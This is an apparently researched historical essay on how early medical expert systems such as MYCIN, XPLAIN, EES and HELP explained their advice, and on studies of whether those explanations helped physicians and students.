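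Clancey wanted to keep the short rule for solving ordinary cases and store the longer account beside it, rather than have programs or students always reason from first principles. Many steps in the course of an infection cannot be observed and have to be assumed, and a student who worked through all of them for every patient would be very slow. But the program never uses the longer account. If the text about tetracycline were wrong, MYCIN would prescribe exactly as before, so its performance would not reveal the mistake.

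An explanation can help students remember a rule even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. But it would be a poor guide to when the rule fails, so an explanation that helps students pass an examination may not prepare them for unusual patients.

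The objection is stronger against the strategy in NEOMYCIN. A chemist can check what tetracycline does to bone, but there is no similar way to check whether Beckett's advice described how he reached a diagnosis. Clancey was careful not to claim that physicians consciously follow such general statements, or even know the patterns exist. That may not matter for teaching, since a procedure can be worth learning even if experts no longer follow it step by step. But then the evidence for the procedure has to come from how students perform, and Clancey's came from one good student.

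### Whose knowledge was it?

By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt the project's underlying assumption that a program with the experts' rules has their expertise. In the 1970s he had labelled his printed list of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". On this view, a rule base is only a description of expertise, written by particular people for a particular purpose.

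GUIDON was based on the idea that programmers could transfer knowledge from experts to rules, and a tutor could then transfer it from the rules to students. Clancey compared these programmers to priests who receive the word from above and hand it down as commandments. The idea of transfer left out how much the programmers had contributed by inventing concepts and deciding what to omit. It also left out a practising physician's knowledge of where a classification of diseases came from, who disagrees with it, and when it misleads. A student who has memorised NEOMYCIN's groups of diseases has learned none of this.

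He still thought that the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up, and corrected only one word of his earlier analysis. He had called NEOMYCIN's strategy "domain-independent" and now preferred "domain-general", because the metarules apply to many subjects but still need knowledge of each one, such as medicine. His change of view came from reading research on how people learn by taking part in a community's work, not from a new experiment. One can accept his point about descriptions without accepting all of that research.

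It did lead him to a different idea for a lesson. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would give students the original MYCIN and some cases that showed what it could do, then challenge them to defeat it by finding new patients in the clinic for whom it gave the wrong answer and explaining why it had failed. MYCIN's own explanations might have served quite well for this, because a student looking for the fault would need to see exactly which rules the program had used, as the expert did in Davis's session with TEIRESIAS. The student would still have to learn the medicine behind those rules elsewhere.

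## Could a program justify its advice as well as report its steps?

Clancey wanted to store the reasons for MYCIN's rules beside the rules, though the program would never use them. William Swartout, then at MIT, looked for a way for a program to use such reasons. His example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Gorry had built with Pauker and Silverman to help physicians set the dose of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A poisonous dose is only a little larger than a useful one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The program lowered the initial dose for patients who were likely to be sensitive, then adjusted it after the physician reported the patient's response.

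### What the translated code left out

Swartout gave the program its first explanations in 1977 by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN did. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) prints the explanation for hypercalcemia, or high calcium in the blood. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is getting calcium through a vein, the program sets "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, and otherwise to 1.00. A physician can guess that 0.75 means a quarter less digitalis, but the explanation leaves out both the dose and the reason calcium affects it. Typing WHY when the program asked for the calcium level did not help much. The answer was that the program's goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium.

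Some of the translated steps were only record keeping for the program. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, the program reported that it had added the disease to one list, removed it from another, set a factor to 0.67 and added the disease to a third list. The report was accurate, but only setting the factor affected the treatment, and the physician had to pick that step out from the other three.

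A programmer could have supplied the missing reason as canned text, which is English written in advance and attached to a part of the program. This is easy in a small program. But a programmer who later changes the code may forget to update the text, which makes the explanation false. Someone also has to foresee every question, as the writers of branching lessons did. And because the program doesn't represent what its stored sentences mean, it cannot shorten an explanation for a user who has already heard half of it, or point out that it resembles an earlier one.

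Like MYCIN, the program could work without the reasons for its steps. Swartout compares it to a cook who can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

### What users asked in 1979

In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows (physicians in specialist training) run the program and ask questions aloud as they thought of them. He answered the questions himself, recorded the sessions and read through the transcripts. He found three main kinds of question:

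- **How the program works something out.** One user asked how it calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than the user had expected.
- **Why a step is reasonable.** Another asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.
- **What the program means.** When the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, a user was unsure how to answer, because it was abnormal but not changing.

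Translating the code could answer questions about how the program worked, but the code contained nothing about surgery and sensitivity. The confusion over "stable" was even harder to resolve, because the program would have needed information about what the user thought the word meant.

Swartout calls the trials informal and did not analyze them formally, so they do not show how common each kind of question was. Users may also ask a person things that they would not bother to type. Still, the transcripts add to Teach and Shortliffe's survey, which found that physicians wanted explanations but did not cover what those explanations should contain. In the transcripts, some users considering a particular patient's dose wanted the medical reason for it.

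### A program that wrote the advisor

The programmer who writes a system like the Digitalis Therapy Advisor knows why calcium matters, but the finished program doesn't contain that knowledge. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore used an automatic programmer, which he called the Writer, to write the advisor and record the decisions it made while doing so.

The Writer used two kinds of knowledge. The domain model held facts about the body and the drug, mostly as links between causes and effects. The domain principles held methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. Swartout compares the facts to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, and the methods to what they learn in the next two by watching experienced physicians. The facts alone are not enough to decide what to do. For example, the domain model recorded that too much digitalis can cause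 a dangerous heart rhythm, but not how to prevent it.

The Writer got from these stores to a rule about calcium as follows.

1. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity, that is, to allow for anything that would make the usual dose poisonous.
2. It looks for a principle that serves this goal and finds one that applies to any drug. If a finding can cause a dangerous change in the patient, and more of the drug can cause the same change, then the program should reduce the dose when the patient has that finding.
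3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and life-threatening rhythm. More digitalis also increases automaticity, so high calcium fits. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
4. It puts "high calcium" and "digitalis" into the blanks in the principle. The result is an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high and otherwise to leave it alone.
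5. It breaks this instruction down further until only operations that the computer can carry out directly are left, such as multiplying two numbers.

The Writer also had to determine what the advisor should do for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. It checked in the domain model that neither condition causes the other, because if one did, the advisor would be correcting twice for one problem. It also checked that the two together are worse than either alone. Both checks passed, so the Writer had the advisor reduce the dose twice, one reduction after the other. It made each reduction a multiplication because repeated subtraction could have produced a dose below zero.

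As it worked, the Writer built a tree that linked every instruction to its goal and to the facts and principle behind it. Swartout called this tree the refinement structure, and XPLAIN's explanations came largely from it.

### The answer the physician gets

In a printed session, the new advisor prompts for the patient's potassium level and the physician types WHY. The advisor replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the advisor reduces the dose if potassium is low. When the physician types WHY again at the next question, about calcium, the reply is shorter. High calcium "also causes increased automaticity", so the advisor treats it like low potassium. The reply omits the rest of the chain because the advisor has a record of having just explained it.

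The physician can also ask afterwards what the advisor did. In another example, the patient's calcium is 13, which is above the threshold of 11, so the advisor multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The explanation no longer includes the record-keeping steps, because Swartout had marked them in the domain principles as of interest only to programmers. Somebody maintaining the advisor could still display them.

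The part about automaticity describes how the Writer derived the advisor's instructions, not what the advisor did for this patient. The advisor compared two numbers and multiplied two others, and never used the domain model. But the reasons did affect the advice. If somebody deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new advisor would no longer reduce the dose for high calcium.

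XPLAIN could not justify the numbers it used, because the Writer prompted the developer for any number it needed. The old program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10, whereas the new one multiplied it by 0.8 if calcium was above 11, and XPLAIN had no reason to give for either change. A physician could find out why the dose was lower, but not why it was lower by a fifth. When the advisor looked for signs of poisoning, it gave weights of 4, 2 and 1 to signs that were highly, moderately and not at all specific to digitalis. It could print the formula but could not justify the weights.

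XPLAIN also could not show a physician how important it was to follow its advice. Swartout imagines a program that recommends, at eleven at night, waiting three hours before the next dose. A few hours make little difference with digitalis, so it would be sensible to give the drug earlier and let the patient sleep, but the physician would have to know already that the timing was flexible.

Building the new system exposed a mistake in the old program before any physician saw an explanation. The old program treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. In the new system, myxedema failed the test of whether its effects add to those of the other conditions. Swartout's group then found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should have accounted for myxedema when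 calculating how fast the body gets rid of the drug. The old explanation had reported the factor of 0.67 accurately without revealing this mistake. It is a single case, but it suggests that having to state reasons can improve a program as well as its explanations.

### Questions about the explanation itself

After Swartout moved to the University of Southern California, he and his colleagues turned XPLAIN's approach into a general framework for building expert systems, called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) presented EES as a way to make such programs easier to maintain as well as to explain.

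EES kept facts and methods separate and added definitions of the program's terms, so that users could ask what a word meant. This partly helps the user who was puzzled by "stable". When no method matched a goal, EES's automatic programmer could restate the goal, for example by turning "evaluate symptoms" into a separate goal for each symptom. It recorded the restatement for later explanations.

The project's main example, the Program Enhancement Advisor, gave programmers advice such as replacing the LISP command SETQ with SETF. An ordinary expert system would contain only a rule to make that replacement. EES derived the recommendation from the facts that SETF has more general uses than SETQ and that more general commands make a program easier to maintain. Paris concedes in the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, that some programmers will not think this change helps. The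 reason is especially useful to them because it shows what they disagree with.

Johanna Moore worked on how a program should respond when a user does not understand an explanation. Earlier programs could express each explanation in only one way, so a user who found it unclear could only read it again. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) had the program plan each explanation and keep the plan. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, print the plan behind the advice about SETF. The program's goal is to get the user to replace SETQ with SETF, so it recommends the change and then looks for a way to persuade the user. From its many stored differences between the two commands, it selects the one that bears on maintenance. SETQ can store a value only in a simple variable, while SETF can store one in any "generalized variable".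 According to the program's record of what this user knows, that term is new, so the plan adds a definition.

Because the program stores its plan, it can look up what each sentence was meant to achieve. If the user does not follow a definition, the program can explain the term another way, such as by analogy with something familiar. People often express confusion vaguely, so a program may not be able to tell which part of an explanation they mean. *Pointing* proposed that users point to the unclear part on the screen.

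Moore and Paris report that developers also used EES to build programs that found faults in a space station and in computer networks, and one that helped physicians choose treatments in a cardiac intensive care unit. Many of the explanation strategies carried over from one program to the next.

### Fitting a chain of causes to the listener

MYCIN gave a specialist and a first-year student the same explanation. At Stanford, Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) addressed this problem in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. Their prototype stored medical knowledge as chains of causes. The builder rated every concept in a chain for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

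By default, the program mentioned concepts whose complexity was between the user's level and two points above it. It skipped simpler concepts as obvious and harder ones as too detailed, then linked those that remained. It always mentioned the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

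The table shows what happens when users ask how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. These glands in the neck control the level of calcium in the blood.

| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More cyclic AMP (a chemical signal in cells) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
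| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Stones made of calcium | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A user at level 3 first learns only that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. At level 6, the calcium in the blood would be too simple to mention, but it is kept because its importance is rated 8. By the same rules, a user at level 7 would hear about cyclic AMP but no longer about bone breakdown or calcium in the blood. Users chose their own level, so choosing one point higher would remove two well-known steps. The ratings also came from the builder's judgment, and Wallis and Shortliffe hoped that a later program could work them out.

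Their program handled uncertainty better than MYCIN, which could only print a number such as .8. When a laboratory finds raised bilirubin, a product of broken-down blood cells, in the fluid around a fetus, the program infers that the fetus's blood cells may be breaking down. If asked why, it explains that the breakdown releases bilirubin into the fetus's blood, from which it passes into the fluid. It adds that the reverse inference is less certain because the mother's blood can also get into the fluid after an injury or an earlier test, so a physician knows what else to rule out.

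The first half of that answer was canned text. Builders have to stop dividing a chain into smaller steps somewhere, and Wallis and Shortliffe let them attach a written summary at that point. Wallis and Shortliffe also left things out of the kidney stone example to keep it simple. One omission is that parathyroid hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium, which reduces the amount in the urine and so works against the rest of the chain. A program can tailor an explanation using only what its builder put in, so even the fullest version here would omit this opposing effect.

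### A second line of reasoning for the user

Swartout, Wallis and Shortliffe all built explanations from the knowledge behind the program's advice. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson argued against starting from that knowledge. They wrote that most explanations were "little more than a trace" of detailed steps, which suited the people who maintained a program much better than those who used it. Because a good explanation often has to rearrange the reasoning and bring in other information, they had a separate process work out the explanation after the expert system had reached its answer.

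*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning, which is the steps that produced the answer, from the line of explanation, which is the steps offered to the user. The explainer takes some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using textbook knowledge if necessary. In an invented example, an expert system attributes a patient's kidney stones to overactive parathyroid glands after adding up points for 40 findings. A list of all 40 scores would be accurate but almost unreadable. The explainer could instead pick out the high calcium and the thinning bones and show how overactive glands cause both.

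Wick points out that human experts do much the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, and when someone asks, they fill the gaps with what they know of the subject. He suggests this freedom may be one reason people explain things so well. It would also let the builders of expert systems choose whichever method gave the best answers, even if users couldn't follow it.

Moore and Paris defended the opposite principle, which they called fidelity. It held that an explanation deserves trust only if it reflects what the program knows and how it reasoned, and they thought that only text generated from the knowledge used to solve the problem could ensure this. But they were willing to adapt explanations to the listener, and their own planner chose its arguments to persuade. Swartout had even proposed that programs tell "white lies". A later version of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor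 reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, and he suggested that the program first describe the older, simpler version with a single threshold, and then explain how the new version differed.

The danger of a separate line of explanation is easiest to see when the answer is wrong. Suppose most of the points against the parathyroid glands came from a mistyped laboratory result that the explainer did not select. The list of scores would at least contain the error. The explanation would contain a sound piece of medicine that had little to do with the program's conclusion, and a physician could check every sentence of it without finding the fault. Swartout wanted explanations to reveal when a program was being pushed beyond what it knew, and this one would conceal it. (Post-hoc explanations of deep networks, which also come from a separate method, face the same objection.)

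Wick's partial answer was that the explainer could serve as a second opinion. If it reaches the same conclusion by another route, confidence in the expert system's conclusion can increase. If it tries to justify a rule that the system learned from experience, it may find exceptions that the system missed. This is an advantage only if the explainer can report that it found no good argument, because an explainer that always produces a convincing argument would not be a check on the system.

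Human experts reconstruct their reasoning partly because they have forgotten it, but a program can save every step, which weakens the comparison between them. Faithful explanations may also have suited users better than Wick believed. He calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but best suited to the people who build expert systems, yet its answer on calcium is about the heart and contains nothing about programming.

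According to Wick, researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explaining was a task on the same level as solving the problem, and by 1993 most participants agreed that it was. Wick was describing the reception of his own idea, and Moore and Swartout, whom he counts among its supporters, had accepted it without giving up fidelity. The reconstructed account may well be better for a student who wants to understand kidney stones. A physician deciding whether to trust the program needs to know whether an explanation is reconstructed, and should also be able to see the program's own steps.

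### The price of writing it down

All these methods needed knowledge that an expert system could run without, and people had to write it by hand. XPLAIN rebuilt the parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor that anticipated and assessed poisoning, but not the parts that judged whether the drug was working or calculated how fast the body removed it. Swartout expected that adding them would take a fair amount of programming but not be very difficult. Paris describes capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design as "a daunting task", and EES captured only the parts that mattered most for explanations.

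Swartout first planned to write the record of design decisions by hand, because he thought an automatic programmer would be too hard to build. He found that once the facts and principles were explicit enough to support explanations, getting a program to write the advisor from them took relatively little extra work. He also concluded that nobody was likely to find a much easier way to produce explanations based on an understanding of the program. Working backwards from a finished program to the reasons for it would take just as much medical knowledge, and the same code might fit several reasons.

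Builders could make up for some of the work by reusing the knowledge. The principle behind the rule about calcium is not specific to digitalis, so an advisor for another drug would need new facts but could keep the principle. Much of the model Swartout wrote to anticipate poisoning also worked for detecting it. Wick and Thompson's approach saves effort differently, because the expert system itself no longer has to be explainable. But someone then has to give the explainer its own medical knowledge, and update both the explainer and the expert system when medical opinion changes.

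## Did early explanations help the people who received them?

Explanations took a lot of extra work to build, so it matters whether they helped anyone. A physician who reads XPLAIN's answer about calcium and digitalis may like it, may lower the dose because of it, may end up with a safer dose than they would have chosen alone, and may remember next month to check a patient's calcium without the program's help. These outcomes are liking, acceptance, better decisions and learning, and early writers often treated evidence of one as evidence of another.

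### MYCIN's blind test

The best-known evaluation of MYCIN measured none of the four. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of physicians for ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student then prescribed for each patient from the same written summary. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

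Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times out of 80, or 65 per cent. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent and the student got 30 per cent. The best Stanford specialist got 50 acceptable ratings, so it is safest to conclude only that MYCIN did about as well as the Stanford specialists on these cases.

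MYCIN's score would probably have been higher if the raters had agreed with one another. For one patient, it prescribed penicillin alone, and so did four of the eight raters. The other four would have added a second drug, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Hiding the prescribers' identities made this a fair test of the advice, but it also meant that the raters saw only prescriptions in a standard format, without MYCIN's explanations. Nobody typed WHY or HOW, or treated a patient with the program's help. Yu and colleagues say MYCIN's ability to justify its recommendations might assist physicians, but they leave open whether physicians would accept the program and whether it would benefit patients.

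### Thirteen trainees in anaesthesia

An experiment with trainee anaesthetists tested the explanations separately from the advice. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) used ALARM, a Bayesian network for interpreting monitor readings during surgery. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it, so a new finding changes the probabilities of the conditions connected to it. Builders of rule-based systems had often claimed that such reasoning was difficult or impossible to explain. A second program, INSITE, tried to explain it by showing which findings counted for and against a diagnosis, which mattered most, and through which chain of arrows a finding had its effect.

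Six residents and seven medical students each worked through ten short cases. For each case, they first wrote down possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. Each trainee could get INSITE's explanations for half of the cases and saw only ALARM's probabilities for the other half. This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

| After consulting ALARM ... | Without explanations | With explanations |
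|---|---|---|
| the trainee added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| wrong diagnoses made up more of the trainee's list | 6 | 0 |
| wrong diagnoses made up less of the list | 13 | 16 |
| an anaesthetist judged the trainee's plans more confident | 19 | 31 |
| the trainee rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
| the trainee rated ALARM's model of the case as too simple | 14 | 24 |

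The explanations mainly kept trainees from adding new wrong diagnoses and did little to remove those they already had in mind. Some trainees added wrong diagnoses after seeing ALARM's probabilities without explanations, even though ALARM had ranked the right diagnosis first. Trainees rated the explained advice as no more helpful than the unexplained advice. If the researchers had collected only these ratings, they would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

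The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Suermondt and Cooper give a probability of .03 that chance alone would produce the difference in new wrong diagnoses. That figure matches a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that explanations do harm. A two-sided test gives about .06. The 130 assessments also came from only 13 people, so they are not independent. The evidence for a difference in how trainees rated ALARM's model is weaker still, with a probability of .10, although Suermondt and Cooper call the difference significant.

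A more basic limitation is that ALARM was right in every case, which the researchers had checked beforehand to avoid misleading the trainees. Trainees could therefore improve just by agreeing with the computer, so explanations that merely persuaded them would have worked as well as explanations that helped them judge. The trainees' harsher view of ALARM's model is weak evidence that they were not just being persuaded. Suermondt and Cooper say they do not know what would happen if the network's conclusion were misleading. Experiments with present-day systems have since studied this question.

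They are less careful about acceptance. They write in their summary that the importance of explanations for getting such systems accepted in clinics had been "demonstrated", but the study they then describe, the 1981 survey, recorded only physicians' opinions.

*Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (Elsaesser, 1987) reports another early experiment, in which explanations of Bayes' rule were acceptable to untrained users and improved their understanding. Understanding how evidence changes a probability is a step towards better decisions, but people can still decide badly after following the reasoning.

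### What students remembered about South America

Researchers tested learning earlier in education than in medicine. SCHOLAR stored its geography facts separately from its teaching procedures, so researchers could change how it taught without changing the facts. *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) reports three experiments that did this, each with eight high-school students who knew almost nothing about South America. Each student studied four countries for an hour each, two with each teaching method, and took a written test three or four days later.

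One method, Tutorial Mode, imitated human tutors. It began with questions to find out what the student knew, corrected mistakes by giving the answer and often a few related facts, and later reviewed what the student had missed. Block-Test Mode imitated the older programmed lessons by presenting a block of facts and then asking about them. Collins made the two methods more alike with each experiment to find out which difference mattered.

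| Experiment | Block-Test Mode | Students' questions in Tutorial Mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight facts at a time, with no review | Allowed, but students asked few | Tutorial Mode better (p < .01) |
| 2 | Four facts at a time, with missed questions repeated at once | Encouraged | Tutorial Mode better (p < .05) |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a second pass through the material | Not offered | No significant difference |

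The gap almost disappeared when students went over the material twice under both methods, and Collins concluded that the second pass had been the main advantage of Tutorial Mode. Repeating a missed question immediately, as in the second experiment, had not had the same effect. This fits a common finding in psychology that people remember repeated material better when the repetitions are spaced out.

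Being able to ask questions seems to have helped only a little. Some students used questions to clear up a point, which was probably useful, while others digressed and never reached the most important facts. The third experiment's results combine the effects of the second pass and of removing questions, so Collins also compared Tutorial Mode scores across the experiments. Scores fell slightly when students could no longer ask questions, but these were different students, and he called such comparisons "tenuous".

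SCHOLAR's students could ask "what" and "where" questions but not "why" questions, so none of this tests the kind of explanation that Clancey wanted for medical students. It is still a reason to interpret such tests cautiously, because if a program that answers questions teaches better than one that does not, the answers may have little to do with it.

*The Effectiveness of an Interactive Map Display in Tutoring Geography* (Collins, Adams and Pew, 1976) reports a test of a version of SCHOLAR with a map on the screen. Places blinked as the program asked about them, and their names appeared after the student had answered. Nine high-school and nine university students each studied three countries for two hours apiece, one with this map, one with a labelled paper map and one with an unlabelled paper map. A test three days after the last lesson showed that they had learned most with the interactive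 map and least with the unlabelled map.

The researchers had expected the map to help with other facts too, reasoning that a student who can picture where Manaus is will remember its climate more easily. To check, they traced each test answer back to how SCHOLAR had taught that item. The interactive map had helped with the location questions it presented visually, but made no significant difference to the rest.

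Of the evidence in these studies, the same tracing comes closest to measuring the effect of explanation. After a mistake, SCHOLAR sometimes added information about the item. For example, it told a student who could not name Lake Maracaibo that the lake is in northwestern Venezuela and that its principal mineral is oil. Students later got right 47 per cent of the items that SCHOLAR had elaborated on once, and fewer than 40 per cent of those it had not elaborated on. Further elaborations added little. However, the researchers did not choose the items for elaboration at random, and students spent longer on those items, so the extra time may explain part of the gain.

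Clancey's main papers on GUIDON do not include a comparable test, so the measured learning gains come from a program that taught the capitals and rivers of South America.

### Which explanations changed people's minds

None of these experiments compared types of explanation. Ye and Johnson (1995) did in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, but they studied twenty practising auditors rather than physicians or students. The auditors assessed the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered three types of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for them, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect.

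This result partly supports Clancey and Swartout, but the experiment measured acceptance, not whether decisions improved. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgment and are hard to check. Medical decisions often fit this description.

*Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the experiments up to then, most of them with expert systems and similar programs. Suitably designed explanations had generally improved people's performance and learning, and had given them a better opinion of the system. But people wanted explanations mainly when a result surprised them, when they wanted to learn, or when they needed a specific piece of knowledge to do their part of the task. They tended to ignore explanations that took much effort to get.

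Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, and tailoring them to the specific case, as ONCOCIN had already done. Even an excellent explanation can have no effect if nobody asks for it, and researchers may miss this in an experiment if participants have plenty of time to explore.

### Why were the medical programs so little used?

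*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* acknowledges that few if any medical programs were regularly advising physicians by 1987. It says that physicians could not reasonably be expected to rely on a program that could not explain itself, but it gives more space to the programs' unreliability. In a rule-based system, new rules interfered unexpectedly with old ones. Programs that compared patients with stored profiles of diseases worked poorly when an illness changed over time or when one disease altered the signs of another. Rule-based systems did better at jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a mistake does less harm, and at a few narrow medical tasks such as interpreting tests of lung function.

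MYCIN could explain itself, and its advice on meningitis had held up in comparison with that of specialists. It went unused because its developers never put it into service, not because physicians rejected it. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers could have tried it in a clinic with little extra work, but they decided against it because it would have been inconvenient for physicians.

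Physicians would have had to retype laboratory results because the project lacked the resources to connect MYCIN to Stanford's laboratory computers. MYCIN also ran on a shared research computer that could not have provided dependable service. The developers had chosen backward chaining largely because it let the program ask narrow questions that needed only a word or two in reply, so it did not have to interpret free English. As a result, a physician who knew the crucial fact at the outset had to wait for MYCIN to ask about it.

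MYCIN would have been hard to keep up to date even if physicians had liked it. Within five years after active work on it ended, its advice was out of date because a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford in the late 1970s, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to get, and the remaining researchers preferred to work on new problems. Explanations can help an expert find an outdated rule, as those in TEIRESIAS were meant to, but a project still needs money to pay the expert.

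There is less evidence that fear of lawsuits kept physicians from using these programs. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the unanswered questions in 1979, and developers often mentioned the issue. But physicians were never offered MYCIN, so its history can't show whether legal concerns would have led them to turn it down.

### A system that did enter practice

Physicians and nurses at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City used a system called HELP every day. Gardner (1999) describes it as the first hospital system to both collect the patient data needed for clinical decisions and contain a medical knowledge base with a program to apply it. Laboratory results, drug orders and nurses' notes went into the same database as part of routine work. HELP checked them continuously and warned physicians if, for example, a drug was unsafe with a patient's other medicines, without anyone having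 to start a consultation or answer a series of questions.

Gardner and Lundsgaarde surveyed the staff in 1989 and 1990 (*Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System*, 1994). Replies came from 246 of 360 physicians (68 per cent) and 374 of 960 nurses (39 per cent). When asked which ways of reviewing data they valued most, both groups put laboratory results first by a wide margin. Physicians ranked drug warnings second, and nurses ranked them fourth. The physicians considered computerized decision support useful and generally did not think it would increase their liability or take decisions away from them.

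Speed mattered a great deal to these users. Nurses consistently complained that the system was slow, although laboratory results appeared in less than four seconds on average. A MYCIN consultation could take half an hour or more.

The published results include no question about explanations. Physicians who added comments most often asked for training or said they had used the system too little to judge it. Several wanted access from home or the office, and a few wanted faster responses. Gardner and Lundsgaarde do not list explanations among the main requests. In the 1981 survey, which asked about programs that most respondents had never used, explanation ranked first. The two questionnaires offered different lists, so the rankings are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that people who work with a system every day notice things other than its explanations.

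HELP may have done without elaborate explanations partly because many of its warnings were easy to verify. A warning that a patient is allergic to the drug just ordered includes its own reason, and the physician can check it by looking at the record or asking the patient. A recommendation to treat for *Pseudomonas* based on several uncertain findings is harder to check and needs more explanation, so HELP's example doesn't show that explanations were unimportant.

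The survey is also limited evidence of success. It measured attitudes, not how the warnings affected decisions or patients. The physicians' forms carried their names, which may have discouraged criticism, and Gardner had helped develop the system. Routine users of HELP were more satisfied than occasional users. Gardner and Lundsgaarde took this to mean that people like the system more as they gain experience with it, but HELP may also have suited intensive care, where staff used it most, better than other departments.

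Of the reasons proposed for the neglect of medical programs, slow data entry and separation from patient records fit these cases best. ONCOCIN and HELP, which both came into use, fitted into existing record keeping, and MYCIN did not. Three systems are too few to settle the question, and they also differed in other ways. HELP's developers had worked on it for about 20 years at one hospital. By the time the survey appeared, the hospital had more than 1,200 terminals, including one at every bedside, and three nurses who worked full time on the nursing staff's computer problems. No university research group could have offered physicians that much equipment and support.

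## How did medical programs that learned from data explain themselves before deep learning?

People had to write every rule in expert systems such as MYCIN, and revise the rules when medicine changed. Another way to build a program was to have a computer work out from past patients' records how much each finding should count. In the simplest of these programs, the numbers used to compute the answer could also serve as its explanation.

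### A balance sheet of evidence

Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984), in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, applied weights of evidence to dyspepsia, or indigestion. A symptom has a positive weight if it counts for a disease and a negative weight if it counts against it. The program adds up the weights, and a list of them explains the total.

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which Gorry's program also used, but written in terms of odds. Suppose that one in five patients at a clinic has a stomach ulcer, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. (The figures here are invented.) A patient has pain at night, which is six times as common in people with an ulcer as in people without one. The symptom's likelihood ratio is therefore 6. The patient also has a good appetite, which is half as common in people with an ulcer, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. The new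 odds are

0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and the probability of an ulcer is 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 43 per cent.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the table, each entry is a natural logarithm multiplied by 100.

| Evidence | For an ulcer | Against an ulcer |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers are uncommon at this clinic (odds 0.25) | | 139 |
| Pain at night (ratio 6) | 179 | |
| Good appetite (ratio 0.5) | | 69 |
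| Total | 179 | 208 |

The balance is 29 against, which converts back to odds of 0.75. A physician can see that the pain is the strongest single piece of evidence, and that an ulcer is still slightly less likely than not, mostly because few patients at the clinic have one. The order in which the program considers the symptoms doesn't change the entries, whereas in MYCIN's running totals strong evidence could look weak because it came last.

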